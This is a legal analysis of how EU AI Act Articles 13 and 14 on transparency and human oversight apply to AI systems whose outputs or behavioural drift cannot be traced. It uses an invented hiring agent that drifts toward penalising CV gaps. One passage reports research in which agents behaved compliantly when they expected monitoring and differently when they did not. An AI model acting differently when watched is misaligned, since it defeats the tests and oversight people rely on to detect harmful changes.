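# Human oversight and transparency under the EU AI Act when an AI system's outputs cannot be traced: Articles 13 and 14 in civil-law countries

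## The duties, the systems and the meaning of an untraceable output

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI according to the risk of its use, banning a few practices, imposing strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and imposing light duties or none on most other systems. Two of the duties for high-risk systems concern the people who work with them: transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). Both assume that people can understand a system's output and intervene when something goes wrong.

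Some newer systems make that harder. Their behaviour changes with use, their output mixes human input with machine-generated material, and afterwards nobody may be able to tell who or what produced a particular result. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives a version of this problem as a reason for the law: it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to judge whether, for example, a hiring decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage. If the result harms someone in Germany, France or another civil-law country, the same difficulty arises in court, where the injured person usually has to prove what caused the harm.

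### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers a system that is a product under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. (The Act calls this kind of check a conformity assessment, whether an outside body or the provider does it.) The second covers systems for the uses in Annex III, a closed list spanning eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on the purpose the provider intends for it, regardless of the technique it uses.

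A provider can exempt an Annex III system from high-risk classification if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Under Article 6(3), this exemption is not available for any system that profiles people. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, since the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems. The Commission also treats several linked components as a single system where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This includes "agentic" set-ups, in which software carries out a task over many steps and chooses how to do it. The Commission's accompanying web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July 2026 as the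 last day for comments on the draft, and even a final version would not bind a court.

The two most important roles are the provider and the deployer. Article 3, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its amended form, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the software company whose name is on the tool is the provider. Often another company is also involved, the developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The Act has separate rules for such models, while Articles 13 and 14 apply to the finished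 high-risk system.

Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and any changes the provider planned in advance. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseer, whom the deployer assigns, must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

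Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The legislators explained in the recitals that they chose these dates because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late. A provider who follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with the duty that standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Providers drafting instructions for use today therefore have no harmonised standard on transparency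 or oversight to follow.

Some systems will stay outside these duties after those dates. A system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a system changes through use, whether the change is significant will be open to dispute. Articles 13 and 14 also do not apply directly to some Annex I products, including aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. For machinery, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

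### What a claimant has to prove in a civil-law country

In a civil-law system, private law rests on a comprehensive code enacted by a legislature, such as the German *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (BGB) or the French *Code civil*. Judges start from the code's general rules and apply them to the case. In practice they rely heavily on earlier judgments, but these do not bind them as precedent binds an English or American court. Most EU member states belong to this tradition, and Ireland is the clearest exception.

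For harm outside a contract, the usual starting point is fault liability, a duty to compensate that depends on proof of careless or intentional wrongdoing. Section 823(1) BGB makes a person liable for unlawfully injuring another's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right, whether intentionally or negligently. Article 1240 of the *Code civil* is wider and requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another to repair it. The two rules cover different kinds of loss, but under both the claimant normally has to prove fault, damage and a causal link, and loses if the evidence leaves the judge unsure of any of them.

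An untraceable output therefore disadvantages the claimant, who loses for lack of evidence even though the defendant built or ran the system and the claimant may never have seen it. Civil codes and EU law soften this starting point in several places, through strict liability (a duty to compensate that does not depend on fault) and presumptions that shift the burden of proof. The AI Act contains no rule on who compensates whom. Its duties apply before any harm occurs, and a regulator enforces them.

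### Fluid agency

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) offer an explanation of why a result can be untraceable even when the machine only ran a program and a person told it what to do. They write mainly with American copyright, patent and tort law in mind. They place AI systems on a scale. Tools such as tax-return software are at one end; they follow fixed rules, so responsibility for the result stays with the user. A hypothetical machine that pursues its own goals is at the other end. Current agents fall in between, because a person sets the goal and the constraints and the system works out the means. Mukherjee and Chang call this middle condition fluid agency and give it three properties.

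The behaviour is stochastic because a language model selects each action by sampling from a set of probabilities, and an agent does this many times in a row. With two plausible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible paths, and a small early difference can lead to a quite different outcome. The behaviour is also dynamic because the system's response depends on everything earlier in the exchange, including its own outputs. The same request can therefore produce different answers at different times.

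Finally, Mukherjee and Chang call a system adaptive when it picks up preferences that nobody stated. Their example is a research agent, a system that searches the web and writes reports. A scholar whose earlier requests stressed comparative constitutional law may find that the agent now adds foreign case law unasked. This can happen because the system carries earlier exchanges forward as context, undergoes further training on users' approvals and corrections, or starts to favour certain sources when it retrieves documents. Some of these mechanisms change only what surrounds the model, which is easy to overlook when a vendor says that "the model has not changed". From here on, "adaptive system" means any system whose behaviour changes after release, whether through retraining, stored memory, feedback or new tools. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment".

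These properties lead to lost attribution through a feedback loop. The system adjusts to its user, while the user picks up the system's phrases and ideas and feeds them back. After enough rounds, an idea in the final report might be the system's imitation of the user or the user's echo of the system, and the text would be the same either way. Mukherjee and Chang call this "unmappability", meaning that in practice no one can reliably assign particular elements of the output to the human or to the system.

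Mukherjee and Chang anticipate the reply that better logs would solve the problem. They answer that a log records a sequence of inputs and outputs but does not show how the system absorbed a piece of feedback, and that even a perfect log could not show where an idea came from. This is persuasive for copyright, where the legal question is who conceived the expression, but less so for damages. A court deciding whether a recruiter's setting caused a rejection does not need to know whose idea the setting was. If an expert can restore the system as it stood, run the same application many times with and without the setting, and show that the applicant usually makes the shortlist without it, the court has decent evidence of cause. The expert needs the system's saved state, and many runs because of the element of chance. Both requirements are practical obstacles, sometimes serious ones, but they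 differ from the impossibility that Mukherjee and Chang describe.

On liability for harm, they argue that tort law can usually find a responsible party as long as either the user's control over the output or the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms remains stable. Fluid agency weakens both. Users believe they have more control than they do because the system hides the difficulty of the task. Joint production makes it harder to trace what caused the harm. The system's purpose can also shift, so that a tool for drafting contracts ends up producing financial forecasts that its developer never tested.

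Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a hiring agent that develops a discriminatory pattern while screening applicants. The bias might come from the training data, the employer's settings or later adaptation. If nobody can tell which, they warn, the employer could profit from the agent and escape liability for the harm. They call this the "enterprise responsibility gap". The gap is probably narrower than its name suggests. Part of it arises because an American doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees does not cover an agent, which is not a person. But Mukherjee and Chang also note that US anti-discrimination law holds employers liable for tools with a disparate impact, even when a vendor built the tool. An untraceable origin matters much less when a legal rule depends on the effect of a practice. Their remedy is to stop tracing origins and treat human and machine contributions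 alike, and its merit does not depend on whether their diagnosis is correct.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The worry is older than language models. In 2004, Andreas Matthias named it the "responsibility gap" in an article on the actions of learning automata. As Mukherjee and Chang summarise it, a machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee when designing it, which makes it hard to hold the manufacturer responsible. The user did not control the act either, so both have a fair excuse and nobody is left to hold responsible. One objection is that the manufacturer could foresee that such a machine would sooner or later do something unplanned, even if it could not foresee the particular act, and was careless to release it without limits. A legislature can also close the gap by imposing strict liability, though this does not settle the philosophical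 question about blame. But in a fault-based legal system the gap is a real possibility, and it widens the more an AI system changes after sale.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system over which they had little control. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver failed to intervene. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and the company's weak risk assessment as a contributing factor. A prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The investigators separated the causes fairly thoroughly, although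 Mukherjee and Chang treat them as entangled, and the blame still fell on the driver. Good tracing therefore does not prevent a moral crumple zone, and Article 14 requires a person in a comparable position for every high-risk system.

### Four things that may be untraceable

Other cases that Mukherjee and Chang collect do involve something that could not be traced, though what that was varies. In Houston, teachers could not meaningfully challenge the scores that threatened their jobs because the algorithm that produced them was proprietary and kept secret. A federal court refused to dismiss their due-process claim before trial. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, a partly automated scheme raised more than 400,000 unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's incomes, and the department lacked the records to reconstruct how it had arrived at particular debts. Only the third case involves human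 and machine input that could not be separated. The artist behind *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning AI-assisted image, entered at least 624 prompts and revisions, and the US Copyright Office found his contribution inseparable from the machine's.

In what follows, an untraceable output is a result that nobody can reliably attribute to a specific human or machine input. Any of four things may be missing, and it helps to identify which in each case. This classification is original to this report and comes from neither the Act nor Mukherjee and Chang.

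The contribution may be untraceable, meaning that no one can establish whether a person or the machine supplied a given element of the result. This is unmappability in the strict sense, and the prize-winning image is the clearest example. Where people and a system have adjusted to each other for months, there may be no fact about who supplied what for a log to record.

The reason for an output may be untraceable. In this case, we know that the model produced the output, and perhaps every input it used, but not why those inputs led to this output rather than another. A large model reaches its answer through billions of numerical operations that people cannot read as reasons. This can happen even when the human contribution is negligible and the system has not changed since release.

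It can also be unclear which component caused a faulty output. An agent may combine one company's model with another company's software, a customer's settings and data from somewhere else, and the fault may lie in any of these or in how they fit together. Often the information exists, but no one has all of it because each firm holds its own logs and guards its own secrets. Contracts and court orders can help with this.

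Identifying the version, the last of the four, depends on whether anyone saved the model, settings and stored memory that were in operation at that moment. If nobody did, the information is permanently lost. The other three also become harder to find, because an expert cannot re-run a case on a system that no longer exists.

All four depend on who is asking. The reason for a score may be a mystery to the teacher and routine to the vendor.

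### A running example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A German retailer uses an agent to rank about 400 job applications a month. A software vendor developed the agent on a general-purpose model from a third company and sells it under its own name. The retailer's recruiters can adjust how much weight the agent gives to factors such as experience and qualifications. They also rate its suggestions as good or poor, and the agent stores these ratings and uses them in later rankings. The vendor first markets the agent in January 2028 and the retailer starts using it that month, so the case falls safely under the new rules.

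The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, and the retailer is its deployer. There is little doubt about the classification, because *Employment*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act help desk, lists automated job-matching and ranking tools among the recruitment uses in Annex III. The exceptions in Article 6(3) do not help the vendor. In a related example, the Commission denies them to a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. A tool that scores people on their working lives also almost certainly profiles them, which rules out the exceptions.

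In month eight, after some 2,800 earlier applications, the agent ranks one applicant too low to be shortlisted. She complains. The recruiters look at the file, but neither they nor the vendor can explain her ranking. Each of the four kinds of untraceability may be present.

| What is untraceable | What it would mean in this case | Who might hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The low rank may reflect the recruiters' own marks, or a pattern that the agent drew from them and that no recruiter intended | Possibly nobody |
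| Reason | The inputs are on file, but nobody can explain why they led to this rank | Possibly nobody; the vendor could test by re-running |
| Component | The cause may lie in the model, the vendor's software or the retailer's settings | Three companies, each in part |
| Version | Weights and stored feedback have changed since, and the model developer may have updated the model | Whoever saved the state of the system that day |

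It is also unknown whether the ranking was wrong. The applicant may have been a weak candidate whom any careful recruiter would have rejected, or she may have lost a fair chance at the job because the agent had come to penalise age or gaps in a CV.

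## Checking which parts of Articles 13 and 14 need a traceable cause

Suppose the rejected applicant complains to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and the vendor tells the authority that it cannot explain her rank. The exact wording of Articles 13 and 14 determines whether the vendor has admitted a breach. The Digital Omnibus postponed both articles but did not change their text, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended Act shows.

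### What each clause requires

The word "traceability" appears in Article 12, on logging, but not in Articles 13 or 14. Article 12 requires a degree of traceability that suits the system's purpose. Articles 13 and 14 mainly concern how the provider designs the system and what the provider tells the deployer.

The table compares each clause with four things that may be untraceable: whether a contribution came from a human or a machine, the reason for an output, the component at fault and the version in operation. Losing one old version does not alone prevent any clause from being met. The last column lists "Version" where losing track of versions would mean that nobody notices the system has changed.

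| Clause | What it requires | What would defeat it if untraceable |
|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Reason, if nobody can say even in general what the output reflects |
| 13(2) | Instructions for use are concise, complete, correct and clear | Version, once the system no longer matches the instructions |
| 13(3)(a) | Instructions give the provider's identity and contact details | None |
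| 13(3)(b)(i) | They state the intended purpose | None |
| 13(3)(b)(ii) | They state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and what may affect these | Version, if performance shifts unnoticed |
| 13(3)(b)(iii) | They describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks | None |
| 13(3)(b)(iv) | Where applicable, they describe the system's technical means of helping to explain its output | None |
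| 13(3)(b)(v) | When appropriate, they report performance for particular people or groups | Version, if performance shifts unnoticed |
| 13(3)(b)(vi) | When appropriate, they specify input data and give relevant facts about training and test data | Component, if the model's developer withholds those facts |
| 13(3)(b)(vii) | Where applicable, they help deployers interpret the output | Reason, as under 13(1) |
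| 13(3)(c) | They list any changes the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | None |
| 13(3)(d) | They describe the oversight measures, including aids to interpretation | None |
| 13(3)(e) | They cover computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | None |
| 13(3)(f) | Where relevant, they describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs | None |
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Version, if a change escapes notice |
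| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Version, if a change creates a risk nobody sees |
| 14(3) | Oversight measures match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use | Version, if the system comes to do more on its own than anyone realises |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can properly understand the relevant capacities and limits, and detect and address anomalies | Version |
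| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | None |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can correctly interpret the output | Reason, as under 13(1) |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | None |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | None |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration | None |

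The thorough mixing of human and machine input that Mukherjee and Chang describe may make authorship impossible to settle, but a system that produces such output can still satisfy every clause of Articles 13 and 14. Article 14(5), which covers certain biometric systems, comes closest to a rule about who contributed what, because Article 12 requires their logs to identify the people who verified the result. This is easy to record because the law keeps the human check separate from the machine's match.

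### A duty to enable people

The table supports reading Articles 13 and 14 as requiring the provider to enable deployers and overseers to do certain things, such as interpret or override an output, without imposing a duty to trace every output to its source. Doctors use laboratory tests similarly. They know what a raised value usually indicates, how often the test is wrong and when to order another, but they rarely know what produced a particular patient's result.

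Article 13(3)(b)(iv) is good evidence for this reading. It is the clause that comes closest to requiring explanations, but it only obliges the provider to describe the system's explanatory capabilities "where applicable". A legislature that wanted an explanation for every output would probably not have written it that way. Article 86 does give some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation, but the obligation falls on the deployer and concerns the system's role in the decision.

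The word "interpret" is the weak point of this reading. To interpret a rank usefully, a recruiter needs to know what it is supposed to predict, which factors usually raise or lower it, how often it is wrong and for which applicants it works badly. Knowing only that a high rank is better than a low one is not enough. If the vendor cannot supply this information, Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) are probably breached, even if the rest of the paperwork is good. Article 14(4)(c) refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", which suggests that the vendor need not invent new ones. But the duty also applies to the design stage, so a regulator could fairly ask why the vendor chose a model that nobody can interpret if one that is easier to interpret would have ranked applicants about as well.

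Another objection is that a power to override does little if the person holding it has no reason to use it. A recruiter who reads only the 20 highest-ranked of 400 applications will never see the low rank she might have corrected. This is a real weakness in how a retailer may organise its oversight, but tracing the cause of each rank would not fix it, because somebody would still have to look at the low-ranked files. Reading a random sample of them would help more.

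On this reading, the vendor's inability to explain one rank is not in itself a breach. The authority would have to ask what the vendor and the retailer can say about the agent's behaviour in general, and whether either would notice if that behaviour changed.

### The case that untraceable drift rules a system out

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that provide agents, seems to contradict this. It concludes that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" on the EU market in compliance with the Act. Drift here means a gradual change in a system's behaviour that did not come from a single decision.

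1. Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. An agent may respond to the same input in different ways, so the provider has to show that the variation stays within the limits it assessed.
2. Nobody can test every possibility in advance, because the number of possible paths multiplies with each step the agent takes.
3. After release, the agent may move outside the assessed limits, for example because it accumulates memories across sessions or combines its tools in ways nobody foresaw. Some such changes count as a "substantial modification", an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. The provider therefore has to be able to recognise one.
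4. If the provider has not saved the agent's tools, memory and rules in a form that it can replay, it cannot distinguish a real shift from ordinary random variation.
5. A provider in that position cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight (Article 14), accuracy and robustness (Article 15), logging (Article 12) and monitoring after sale (Article 72). It therefore cannot lawfully market the agent.

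The conclusion is conditional, and Nannini and colleagues describe how a provider can avoid it. The provider should save the agent's state at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and document how it will decide whether a change is a substantial modification. It is less clear how much these steps help. A footnote adds that no validated methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems have yet been published, which would make the steps hard to apply to those systems. But they also cite work by Rath that measured several kinds of drift in such systems, and they write that a provider need not have solved these engineering problems before marketing. On this milder account, which fits the Act better than their main conclusion does, the provider must have identified the problems, documented its mitigations and set up monitoring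 that would reveal when the mitigations fail.

Some of their paraphrases do not match the Act. For example, they say Article 14(4) requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's "autonomy and adaptiveness". The rule is in Article 14(3), and it refers to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. Adaptiveness comes from the Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1). Elsewhere in the paper they quote the oversight rule correctly.

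They also write that overseers must be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities, but the Act's wording is "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". This slip matters more because nobody fully understands a large language model, so requiring full understanding would exclude any system built on one. They cite Article 15(4) for cybersecurity instead of Article 15(5), but this doesn't affect the argument.

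They also got the timing wrong. In April 2026, they called the requirements "already binding" and their conclusion the current legal position, but the high-risk duties were not due to start until August 2026, and the Omnibus then postponed them. As of December 2026, a company can still market such an agent without breaching Articles 13 or 14. Their conclusion is best read as a forecast of what the articles will require once they apply.

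These errors don't defeat the argument, because the Act contains better support for it than the misquoted words. Article 14(4)(a) requires that overseers be able to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance, which is impossible if the system changes in ways nobody can see. Article 15(1) requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The hiring agent's use of recruiters' ratings is a feedback loop of this kind.

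### An unexplained output and an undetected change

"Untraceable" means different things in the two readings. An unexplained output is a single result whose cause nobody can establish. Untraceable drift, as Nannini and colleagues use the term, is a change in the system over time that its provider can neither detect nor characterise. A system can have either problem without the other.

Suppose the vendor writes 1,000 fictitious applications, half with a gap in the CV and half otherwise similar but without one. In January 2028 it submits them to the retailer's agent, which shortlists 100 from each half. When the vendor repeats the test in month eight, the agent again shortlists 100 of the 500 applications without a gap, but only 60 of the 500 with one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests. The vendor has found a change in the agent's behaviour,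 even if it still cannot explain why the real applicant ranked low. It can warn the retailer, clear the stored ratings or withdraw the agent.

The test works only on a copy of the agent that contains the retailer's stored ratings, because those ratings may have changed its behaviour. A vendor who tests a version without them would find nothing wrong. The retailer's monthly figures are a poor substitute for the test, since a fall in one group's success may reflect a change in who applied that month.

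A second agent might attach a fluent explanation to every rank, while neither company ever runs a test of this kind. Over eight months, it might come to penalise CV gaps while its explanations mention "relevant recent experience". This agent, rather than the first, would have a compliance problem under Articles 14 and 15, although its operators would give a complainant a more satisfying answer.

So the two readings are mostly compatible. A system does not breach Articles 13 and 14 just because people cannot explain single outputs, as long as they can interpret its outputs in general. It does breach Article 14 if people cannot notice that it has changed, and this also makes the instructions for use unreliable, because their accuracy figures may no longer be true.

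They still disagree about drift that a provider can detect but not explain. Nannini and colleagues want drift to be both detected and characterised. This is reasonable if characterising drift means describing its effects, because the provider cannot otherwise decide whether the change affects compliance. If it means finding the cause, that is more than the Act requires. The vendor in the example can address the anomaly by resetting the ratings, even if it never learns which of them caused it.

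The duty also cannot cover every small change. No test catches everything, so a rule that required catching every change would ban all adaptive systems, yet Article 15(4) allows for some on the market. Article 14(4) limits its duties to what is "appropriate and proportionate". The Act sets no numerical threshold, but a sensible one would be a change large enough to make the instructions wrong or to create a risk that oversight is supposed to prevent.

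### Where the Act fits agents badly

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that Article 14 presupposes a form of control that is hard to achieve over an agent, whether or not anyone can trace what it did. An overseer must be able to follow the system's behaviour while it operates, and to halt or reverse it. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for this, particularly if several work together. For an automatic shutdown, someone must specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is difficult for a system meant to handle new situations. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, which does not always exist.

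These problems affect the powers to override and to stop, in Article 14(4)(d) and (e), which need no traceable cause. Even a perfectly logged agent can act before its overseer is able to intervene. If the hiring agent only ranks applicants, a recruiter can correct the ranking at any time before the rejections go out, but if it also sends the rejections, she may lose that chance within a minute. Even from an excellent record, she could then only learn what had already happened. For an agent that sends rejections, a pause before the email goes out is more useful than better tracing.

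An agent's limits are also harder to understand than Article 14(4)(a) may suggest. Gardhouse and colleagues use experiments in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending business. In the first, in 2025, the agent found suppliers and handled orders competently but sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Models have improved a great deal since, so the losses are weak evidence about current agents, but the difference between the two offices still shows that a description of a system's limits may be accurate for one workplace and wrong for another.

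Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that "accuracy", which the instructions for use must state, suits many of the tasks agents perform. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single allocation is correct. Similarly, the hiring agent's vendor can measure how often the agent agrees with experienced recruiters, but the recruiters' choices may also be biased.

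They also point to research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently when they did not. This is a problem for the test with fictitious applications, which reveals drift only if the agent treats them like real ones. A vendor can reduce the risk by mixing test cases into ordinary traffic, but cannot be sure of eliminating it.

Some of the trouble comes from the number of companies involved, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem. The vendor must help recruiters interpret outputs and recognise failures, which requires detailed knowledge of a model that another company built. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the disclosure duties of model developers are not detailed enough for this. The firms that run the databases and online services an agent calls on are often neither model providers nor system providers under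 the Act, so the Act affects them mostly through contracts. An agent that finds a new tool while working may have no contract with the tool's operator.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the provider must specify oversight measures, but they go too far in writing that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions, and Article 13(3)(d) makes the oversight measures part of those instructions. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that they will implement them. Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the Act gives little detail about how to do so, and that much depends on what the provider chose to write.

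They also object more broadly that the Act regulates "artifacts", meaning separate models and systems whose risks are assumed to be fairly stable, while an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it has at the time. This objection is largely right about classification, which depends on the intended purpose, but less fair to the duties themselves. Article 14(3) ties oversight to the context of use, and Articles 13(3)(c) and 15(4) provide for systems that change after release. These provisions still depend on the provider being able to foresee roughly how the system will change, which may well not be possible for some agents.

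### Official guidance by December 2026

Article 96 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification and on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, including Articles 13 and 14. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no timetable for the guidelines on substantial modification, and no guidance from the Commission's AI Office on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour during use. The AI Office's answers to common questions described its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

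The Commission's guidance mostly addresses other questions. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists finished guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that guidelines on transparency followed on 20 July 2026. These concern Article 50, under which people must learn, for example, that they are dealing with an AI system. They do not help providers with the instructions for use required by Article 13.

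Other documents have appeared as drafts. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after missing its statutory deadline of 2 February. They help a company find out whether Articles 13 and 14 apply to it, but not how to comply. Draft guidance on reporting serious incidents dates from September 2025. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* concerns a questionnaire for the assessment that Article 27 requires of certain deployers, mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The retailer in the hiring example would not normally have to complete the questionnaire.

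Companies are also waiting for the harmonised standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, known in draft as prEN 18229-1. In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft that had not reached public consultation. The European standards bodies aimed to finish their work on the Act in the last quarter of the year, and in October this standard was still outstanding. An international guidance document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, went to ballot in November 2025. Following it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity. According to Nannini and colleagues, it also assumes a single system that presents its results to a human reviewer.

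Gardhouse and colleagues expect the finished European standard on accuracy to offer metrics and methods without setting a minimum score. If the standard on oversight does the same, the vendor will still have to decide how large a change in the agent's rankings its tests must be able to detect, and defend that choice to the authority.

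## Setting limits on what the system may change, and who answers for a change

The vendor's conformity assessment describes the hiring agent as the vendor tested it before January 2028. If the agent later changes enough in ways the vendor did not foresee, the law treats it as a new system that needs a new assessment, which a different company sometimes has to carry out.

### When a changed system counts as new

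Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification only if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, whether the modified system goes to new customers or stays with the current one.

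Article 43(4) also covers systems that keep learning after release. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider pre-determined it at the initial assessment and described it, and its effect on performance, in the technical documentation. A provider can therefore assess a range of future behaviour once and let the system change within that range.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make that first assessment. The vendor has to say how far performance may move and show that the agent would still comply at the edges of that range. Writing only that "rankings may change as the agent learns" is not enough, because it covers every change without assessing any. A broader plan therefore needs more testing at the start.

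A planned change must still comply with the Act. The duty in Article 15(4) to reduce biased feedback loops applies even to systems that learn exactly as their providers intended. If the agent has come to penalise gaps in a CV so heavily that it no longer meets the requirements, Article 20 obliges the vendor to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. A new assessment can't replace these steps, because the uncorrected agent would fail it.

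The hiring vendor would carry out a new assessment itself, because under Article 43(2) providers of employment systems assess their own systems without an outside body. This makes the assessment less daunting, but it also means that the same company writes the plan, applies it and judges whether a change went beyond it, at least until an authority asks to see the file.

### Why a test for single updates fits continuous change badly

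The idea of a substantial modification comes from general EU product law. The Commission explains that law in its *Blue Guide*, a non-binding handbook last revised in 2022, on which national authorities rely heavily. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, a software change produces a new product if three things are true:

1. The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
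2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

Whoever made the change then becomes the manufacturer. Updates that do not affect compliance count as maintenance. CERRE notes that even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

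Nannini and colleagues argue that this test suits firmware updates and patches but not agents, and they consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. An update has a date, a version number and an author. The hiring agent takes in recruiters' ratings continuously, and no single rating changes its behaviour noticeably, so there is no obvious time to apply the test. By the time anyone does, the agent may be behaving in ways the risk assessment did not cover. It is also unclear whether a change in the behaviour of an installed copy counts as making the product "available" again.

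Article 43(4) of the AI Act removes the doubt about availability by requiring a new assessment even if the system stays with its current deployer. The Act's definition of "substantial modification" also omits the *Blue Guide*'s condition that the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Read literally, the word "affected" in that definition could cover improvements, which would discourage vendors from fixing weaknesses. A narrower reading fits the *Blue Guide* better: an improvement counts only if it creates a new risk or worsens results for some group.

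Choosing what to compare the system with is harder. Suppose the agent shortlists 20% of applicants with a CV gap in January and about one percentage point fewer each month, reaching 12% in month eight. A vendor who compares each month with the one before will see only differences too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing month eight with January shows that these applicants' chance of being shortlisted has fallen by two-fifths. Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, which supports using January as the baseline.

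CERRE suggests a similar safeguard as an option for the Commission's AI Office, a periodic check on whether small updates that are not substantial alone add up to a substantial change. It also warns about the extra burden and wants routine changes generally to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series, although CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents. The burden looks modest, at least for the hiring vendor. If the vendor has kept its January test results, comparing new results with January's takes no more work than comparing them with last month's.

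### Foreseen adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by which an agent's behaviour changes, and the legal result differs for each.

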